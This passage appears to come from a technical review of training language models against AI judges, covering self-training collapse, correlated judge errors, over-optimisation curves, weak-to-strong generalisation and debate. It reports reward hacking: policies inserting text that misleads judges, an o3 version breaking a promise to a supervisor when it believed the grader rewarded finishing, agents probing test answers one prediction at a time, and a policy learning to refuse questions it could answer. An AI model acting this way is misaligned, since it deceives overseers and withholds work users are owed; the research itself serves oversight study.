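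Average accuracy can still rise. For example, suppose a policy faces ten problems, each with two possible answers. It is right 60% of the time on six of them and 30% of the time on the other four, so its average accuracy is 48%. Training on majority votes eventually makes it always right on the first six and always wrong on the other four, which raises its average to 60%. But the policy can no longer solve the last four problems, even with repeated attempts, and its confidence no longer helps identify which answers are wrong.

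That would be a ceiling on progress, and in practice accuracy often falls well below it. The calculation treats each problem separately, but in a real network an update made for one problem also changes the answers to others. A policy that answered "1" to every question would have perfectly consistent answers and receive the full reward each time.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to this interaction between problems. It cites an earlier result from the same year in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Each additional problem can strengthen the part of the updates that all the problems share, so adding data can make training less stable, although more data is normally safer. Training did not collapse when the researchers removed this shared part, but it did when they put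 it back. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even in much longer runs, although a confident model can still be wrong. Collapse is harder to predict than to explain, and some of the paper's forecasts were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain why majority voting works as well as it does. It examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a component. If the wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel out, and the policy learns almost what it would have from an answer key.

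Confidence seems to be a worse reward than agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared majority voting with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. A model can raise its self-certainty simply by becoming surer of everything it writes. The results under prolonged training were:

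| Model and subject | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Reward jumped, then performance fell | Complete collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Performance fell as reward rose | Performance fell as reward rose |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Stable | Collapse after about 200 steps |

The only stable run used a model specialised in mathematics, so its majority answers were presumably right more often. The models were all very small, and a stronger one might stay stable for longer. But in one run the reward kept rising while performance got worse, so a developer without an answer key would have had no warning.

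Researchers have tried to slow the drift by adding a second source of feedback. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) trains models to reason about images and uses a frozen judge to adjust the majority-vote reward within fixed limits. The judge cannot drift with the policy, but it cannot improve either. *Co-RL* trains several models together, and each learns from another's majority answer. By the same arithmetic as before, a policy that is right 40% of the time then moves in the right direction if its peer is right 60% of the time. Learning from a peer helps only where the peer makes different mistakes.

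### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equal or better work from another source. Measuring it requires an independent standard of quality, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right.

The research group Epoch AI has such a standard for its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from that work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier round of tests suggests how a model could come to overrate its own output. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A copy of GPT-6 Astra grading that report could easily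 make the same mistake, because whatever led the model to misread the result when writing may also mislead it when grading.

More advanced models do not seem to show less self-preference, and they sometimes show more, according to a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The bias may be small for fiction, however. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by their own character or model family.

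Self-preference does less damage in reinforcement learning than one might expect, because the policy writes every output in the group, and subtracting the mean removes any bonus they all share. It does harm when the bonus varies within the group. For example, the four lighthouse stories have true scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. If the best one is unusual, while the other three are typical of the policy and get two extra points each, the scores become 4, 6, 6 and 6. The best story's advantage drops from +2 to +0.5, the same as that of the two ordinary ones, so training does little to encourage unusual writing. A fixed bonus also does harm whenever the policy's work is compared with someone else's, for example when a judge decides whether a human demonstration is good enough to train on.

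### Correlated errors

Using another company's model as the judge removes self-preference in the strict sense, but may not remove the bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges also favour models that resemble them. One judge in the study, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 models from several developers.

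Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so counting how often they agree is not enough to measure their resemblance. If each is right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81%. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how far two models' agreement, including agreement on the same mistakes, exceeds what their accuracy would produce by chance. They found that this similarity increases as models become more capable.

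Models probably make similar errors partly because they are trained on similar data, with similar methods, and on one another's outputs. The tests may also contribute. Once models can answer all the easy questions, the remaining ones are difficult, ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and any good model may fail them in the same way. Whatever the cause, a judge will tend to miss the errors that the policy makes, and more so as both improve.

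Shared errors also make agreement between judges much less informative. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two research plans 80% of the time. Out of 100 comparisons, the results might be:

| The judges' mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Mostly the same | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| Identical | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

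A second judge helps much more when its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. If two judges each get 20 of every 100 comparisons wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, keeping only the comparisons on which they agree cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. If they share 15 of those 20 mistakes, the same filter cuts it only to 17%. The judges with shared mistakes agree 90% of the time and the unrelated ones 68%, so the pair that looks more reliable gives weaker evidence. Averaging a larger group of similar judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share either.

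Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model learns to produce more of the bad plans that both judges accept, and the judges continue to agree. The problem doesn't show up in their agreement rate, but a fairly small number of expert labels can reveal it. Of 100 comparisons also judged by an expert, the two judges would both be wrong on about 4 if their mistakes were unrelated and about 15 if their mistakes were mostly the same.

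## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a weaker or flawed judge

Training against a judge can go badly even if the judge misgrades only one output in a thousand on a test, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well by mistake. In *judge hacking*, the policy earns reward through the judge's errors instead of through better work. This can happen without any intent, and a judge weaker than the policy usually makes more errors that the policy can exploit.

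### How a rare error becomes a common output

An earlier section described a policy that ends one story in 1,000 with a note telling the judge that the story is a masterpiece. Suppose the note always fools the judge, and each training step multiplies the odds of a note by 1.1. Notes then appear in 1% of stories after 24 steps, 9% after 48, 49% after 72 and 90% after 96. Someone who read 50 stories at step 24 would have a 60% chance of finding no notes.

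Best-of-N selection produces the same error without any training. A batch of 16 stories has a 1.6% chance of including at least one with a note, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The larger batch also contains more good stories, but if any story has a note, the judge will pick that one.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

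score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in the judge's scores varies from one grading to the next, so over many samples it pushes the policy in no particular direction. Bias is the same for every output of a certain kind, such as long stories, and so pushes the policy the same way at every step. Reward hacking begins when training keeps raising the part of the score that comes from bias after true quality has stopped improving.

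### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised before this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the score the large model gave it, called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

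They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀:

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the reverse divergence from on-policy distillation, with the starting policy in the teacher's place. For best-of-N, it depends only on the number of samples:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

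best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks where α − 2βd = 0, at d = α/(2β), and its value there is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples:

| Samples (N) | KL | Distance d | Gold score |
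|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 samples gives a worse answer than choosing among 16. Stopping early loses little, because 16 samples already give 90% of the best possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

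For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-N does for the same gain, so distances can't be compared between the two methods.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, then for an answer with a given proxy score,

expected true lead = proxy lead × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

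where a lead is the distance above the average score. If the two variances are equal, an answer that the proxy puts two points above average is really one point above on average, and an answer four points above is really two points above. The proxy promises too much, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it will go on rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping.

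Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and halving β doubles the height of the best-of-N peak. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did no more than stopping early would have. Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model should help more. If α and β stay the same in each round, dividing the distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

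A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. That is surprising if judge hacking depends on how much more capable the policy is than its judge, but the comparison covered only two sizes of policy.

### The judge's own accuracy and its lead over the policy

Wang tested this question directly with 12 pairings of a policy and a judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was grade-school mathematics. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward came from the probability they gave to "Yes" when asked if the solution's final answer was correct. Six of the pairings show the range of results over 150 training steps:

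| Policy | Judge | Share of answers the judge accepted | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

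These runs don't show the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings. To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5 points, so its judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2 points, which could be chance, so a better judge might not have improved it either. But with true answers it ended at 0.32, so the judges almost certainly caused the falls to 0.09 and 0.02.

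The accepted errors looked like ordinary work. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured the gap between a judge and the policy trained against it as logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and the *AUC* is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge counted as having failed once its acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. If the gap determines how fast hacking proceeds, a judge with a larger gap should take at least as long to fail. But the 3B judge, paired with the 0.5B policy at a gap of 2.40, failed after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge, paired with the 1.5B policy at a gap of 1.49, failed after about 90. In a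 second comparison, the judge with the larger gap also failed sooner.

Across all 12 pairings, how badly the policy fooled its judge by the end had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. This suggests that the judge's accuracy is the better explanation, but 12 pairings with only two to four runs each are too few to separate the two statistically. The judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how badly it was fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers accepted rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

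The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different generation of Qwen models, so any effect of its size is hard to isolate. The gap may matter more when the judge really is weaker, and a Google DeepMind study of debate found that making such a judge even weaker sped up hacking.

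Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern in models trained on their own judgements. On the same kind of mathematics problems, with the policy's reasoning suppressed, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The errors also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel of three judges that had to agree still accepted 55% of them. In Wang's experiments, errors that fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama model, while those that fooled stronger Qwen judges did so more often. A weak judge may have flaws that other models don't share, while errors that get past a strong judge are more likely to convince any model.

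Zhou eliminated these false acceptances by having the judge commit to its own answer first. This works when the judge can check whether two answers match, but writing its own short story first would not help it much in assessing whether another story is good.

### A policy that also fooled the gold judge

Many developers hope that judges will be harder to exploit if they reason before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary requests to an assistant in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

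The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies hacked them at every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while their gold score fell. A larger judge only raised the peak gold score and delayed its fall, much as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models.

Liu and colleagues first used distillation to teach the reasoning judges the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against these judges kept improving according to the gold judge too. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast.

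Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to mislead both judges. It had stopped doing what the user asked and added text that misrepresented what the task required and how good the answer was. All 100 outputs they checked from one policy did this. The gold judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about the trick.

That policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also did well on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above much stronger models. Policies built on two other base models did less well on this benchmark, so the trick doesn't always carry over.

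This undermines experiments that rely on a gold judge. A rising gold score shows real improvement only while the gold judge is hard to fool. Liu and colleagues found the problem because they read the outputs themselves.

### When judges that reason train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit to predict which had received more votes. The smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's choices. Some only named the winner, while others reasoned first.

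At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human stories more often than the answer-only judges did. But according to the gold judge, the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their policies' average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. After their peak, policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

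Increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with one of 8 billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

Part of the conflict may come from how each team trained its reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a judge for reaching the right verdict but did not supervise its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained some judges this way, without the gold judge's reasoning, and policies hacked them just as they hacked the judges that did not reason. So in both studies, reasoning gave little protection when a judge had developed it only to reach the right verdict. Raychev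 and colleagues could not have trained their judges on the gold judge's reasoning, because their gold judge gave its verdicts without reasoning.

This does not explain why answer-only judges worked for Raychev and colleagues and failed for Liu and colleagues. Training length may matter, since the story runs lasted about 460 steps and the assistant runs up to 1,200. The training methods also differed, and the story judges chose between two outputs instead of scoring one. But Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compared pairs, and policies hacked the ones that did not reason.

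Similarity to the gold judge could instead explain the results of both studies. In each, the judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the best results. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, as did the most successful judges. A judge that closely resembles the gold judge probably shares its blind spots, and a policy can exploit a shared blind spot without lowering its gold score. The deceptive answers that Liu and colleagues found are a clear example of this.

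The stories give some reason for the same suspicion. In one run with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and picked the answer-only side's in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Human readers could settle which policies wrote better, but neither study had them make that comparison.

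### Test accuracy and value in training

Before training begins, a developer can measure how often a judge agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues' results show how little this can reveal. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
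| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from verdicts alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through deception |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a version of a reasoning judge saved partway through training produced a better policy than a later version did, even though it agreed with the gold judge on fewer test pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

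A fixed test measures a judge's average accuracy on existing outputs. Training pushes the model toward the outputs that the judge overrates most, and the model soon produces text unlike anything in the test. Two judges with the same test accuracy can differ greatly on that new text. Ye and Benton's score-only judges also failed early in training.

Test accuracy still has some value. In Wang's experiments, the judge's AUC tracked how deeply the policy fooled it. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers, which are much closer to what the judge will score in training than answers from other sources. Retesting the judge on the policy's latest outputs should be even more informative, but it requires new trusted verdicts.

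### Which of a judge's errors spread

Some of a judge's errors affect only the outputs it misjudges, while others change how the policy behaves on new prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) separated the two in 814 training runs. Their policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters and could either answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

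When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy learned to repeat that answer to the same question, but its answers to other questions barely changed. The judge's correct knowledge didn't carry over either. Even training against an answer key or a much stronger judge improved only about one in 100 answers to new questions. This makes sense because learning one country's capital doesn't help a model name another's.

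When a judge rejected most of the correct answers to one kind of question, the policy did learn to refuse that kind of question. To train the policy to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer, Yue and Vance made one judge strict, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly answered 12 that asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, a Llama policy was tested on questions outside the training set, and it refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals that it had named correctly before training. It had not forgotten them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

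They confirmed the cause by copying another judge's verdicts and changing only the 12 on former capitals. The policy refused to name 31% of the capitals it knew when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were.

Training also greatly amplified a moderate bias. One judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained against it refused 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of questions about present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss of correct answers, because the judges tended to reject the same ones. The usual statistics did not reveal the problem either, because random rejections at the same rate led to about as many refusals overall, spread over other questions.

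The same thing could plausibly happen with research plans. A judge that slightly undervalues theoretical work could teach a policy to stop proposing it after only a few low scores. Useful lessons might also spread if they concern a whole kind of output, since "every plan needs a control group" applies to far more plans than any single fact does. In Yue and Vance's runs, preferences about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions, and training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer ones every time. They did not establish whether doubts about a category spread in open-ended writing.

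### Predicting what a policy will exploit

A judge may have many flaws that a given policy will never find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Some judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one will accept a lone bracket, or a bare statement that the answer is correct. For each pattern of this kind, they calculated its *exposure*:

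exposure = outputs per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose the policy writes 256 outputs per step. If 2% of them contain only a bracket and the judge accepts 60% of those, bracket outputs receive about three rewards per step. If 0.5% contain a bare claim of correctness and the judge accepts 90% of those, they receive just over one. The policy should exploit the bracket first, even though the judge accepts the claim at a higher rate.

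Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily took over first in only six. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were right. Patterns with higher exposure took over sooner, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

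All 12 cases involved difficult problems, where GRPO gives a larger advantage to a trick that the judge accepts. A trick that earns the only reward among eight outputs has an advantage of 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six of the eight earn a reward. GRPO therefore reinforces the judge's errors most strongly on problems the policy can't yet solve, which are the problems developers most want it to learn from.

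Exposure also explains how a more accurate judge can be less safe. One judge had a test accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on difficult problems, but exploited the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%.

The method has so far worked only in an artificial setting. The untrained policy produced these patterns 19 times in about 175,000 outputs, too rarely for any to take over, so Lyu and colleagues trained it to produce them before reinforcement learning began. They used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 14 known patterns. To predict how a policy would hack a judge of stories, researchers would first need a list of the judge's likely errors. The method also predicts only the first pattern to take over,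 and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily eventually replaced it.

### Learning to side with the grader

A policy that has learned what graders tend to reward can target their errors instead of finding them by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model *reward-seeking*, which means doing what it believes its grader will reward even when its users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one trying to do what its users and developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

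The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents implying that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

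They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, although this trend was weak or uncertain on some of the tasks. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's behaviour changed much less during training, which suggests the trend was specific to the grader.

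In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty, and far less honest otherwise. A test of only the first condition would have shown an improvement.

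Reward hacking seems to make a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about the grader. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, changing those beliefs shifted the model's choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The evidence that ordinary training has this effect comes from a single run of one model, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

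If the tendency is general, the predictions described above are less reliable. Lyu and colleagues estimate how often a policy will use a trick from how often it did so before training, but a model that reasons about its grader can start using a trick as soon as it works out that the grader would accept it. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

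## How a weaker supervisor can still give useful feedback

A policy trained by reinforcement learning against a weak judge produces more and more of whatever the judge overrates. A weak supervisor does less damage if it labels a fixed set of examples once and a stronger model learns from those labels, because the supervisor's mistakes cannot multiply during training. The stronger model can even become more accurate than its training labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) called this *weak-to-strong generalisation* and found it in nearly every setting they tried.

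### How a student can beat its supervisor

The size of the effect depended on the task. On 22 sets of two-choice questions about language, common sense and ethics, the strong students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. That task is the closest of the three to grading stories or research plans.

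Suppose a supervisor labels research plans as sound or unsound and gets 80% of them right. If its mistakes follow no pattern that the student model can detect, the rule that fits the labels best is the true one, which agrees with 80% of them. A student that learns this rule is right every time. But suppose the supervisor's only mistake is to pass every unsound plan that is long. The student can then fit every label by learning to pass any plan that is sound or long, and it will be right only 80% of the time.

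Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple linear student. They split the supervisor's mean squared error into a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it cannot:

supervisor's error = reproducible part + irreproducible part

student's error = reproducible part + floor,

where the floor is the error that would remain if the student trained on true labels. The student wins if the irreproducible part is larger than the floor. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and the floor is 2. If the student can reproduce only 1 of the 5, it ends with an error of 3 and beats its supervisor. If it can reproduce 4, it ends with 6 and does worse.

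Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore help the same student by very different amounts. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to tell which is better, so a developer needs some correct labels to choose. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many supervisors there are to choose from, not on how complex the student is. The exact formulas do not apply to fine-tuning a language model, because that process is not linear.

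The student also needs some knowledge of its own, which it gets from pre-training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examines whether differences in what the two models know can explain how a supervisor with 70% accuracy could raise a student from 60% to 75%. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that a student can surpass its supervisor if pre-training has already brought it close enough to the right solution. The student's progress then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

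In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though their training rewarded copying. This may not hold when the supervisor is a person, because a large model has been trained on so much human writing that it can probably predict a hurried reviewer's mistakes. Little in its training would have taught it to predict the mistakes of a small language model.

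### When the student learns the mistakes too

A student that fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the true answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses the same rise and fall in small neural networks, where a student with plentiful data corrects wrong labels early in training and can lose the benefit later.

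More weak labels can also hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes two cases in a simple mathematical model. In one, the student improves on its teacher only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. In the other, extra labels help as long as the student is large enough.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues' best remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. Like sharpening, it works only if the student's confident answers tend to be right.

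Another remedy is to remove the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts when the weak teacher is reliable, and keeps only the labels predicted to be reliable. But a weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so filtering tends to remove those questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering alone left too few good questions, and the student then did poorly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on mathematics it recovered the whole performance gap for some models.

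In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods of training a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, four known methods recovered at most 23% of the gap after two of the researchers spent seven days tuning them. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

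One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model initially gives answer A a 70% probability of being better than B. The supervisor picks B, and its labels on such pairs are right 60% of the time. Multiplying the odds of 70:30 by 40:60 gives 28:18, so A still has a 61% probability of being the better answer. The student trains on that estimate instead of the supervisor's label. The method then uses the improved student to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeats the process.

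The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% overstates their success. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, and some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried the method described above on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they asked only for an immediate choice without reasoning.

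*Allspark* (2026) describes some newer methods that train the weak model, measure how its behaviour changed, and apply the same change to the strong model. These methods do not use the weak model's labels. The extrapolated teachers described earlier rely on the same idea, but here the direction of improvement comes from a smaller model.

### Adding a critic to the judge

A fixed set of labels cannot grade the new stories or plans that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, so the developer needs a judge that stays reliable as the policy changes. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed helping the judge with a *debate*, in which two strong models argue before a weaker judge and are trained to win. They hoped that a flaw would be easier to expose than to defend. Another team later trained debaters without making the judge significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models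 to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported an early success.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents judge hacking. The policy was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the competition-style mathematics problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. One round went as follows:

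1. The policy thinks privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as critic. It reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
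5. The trainer updates the model on its work in both roles.

For comparison, the researchers trained the policy with the same judge but no critic, and also with the true answers as the reward. In the first two cases they used the true answers only to measure progress on problems outside the training set:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
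| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
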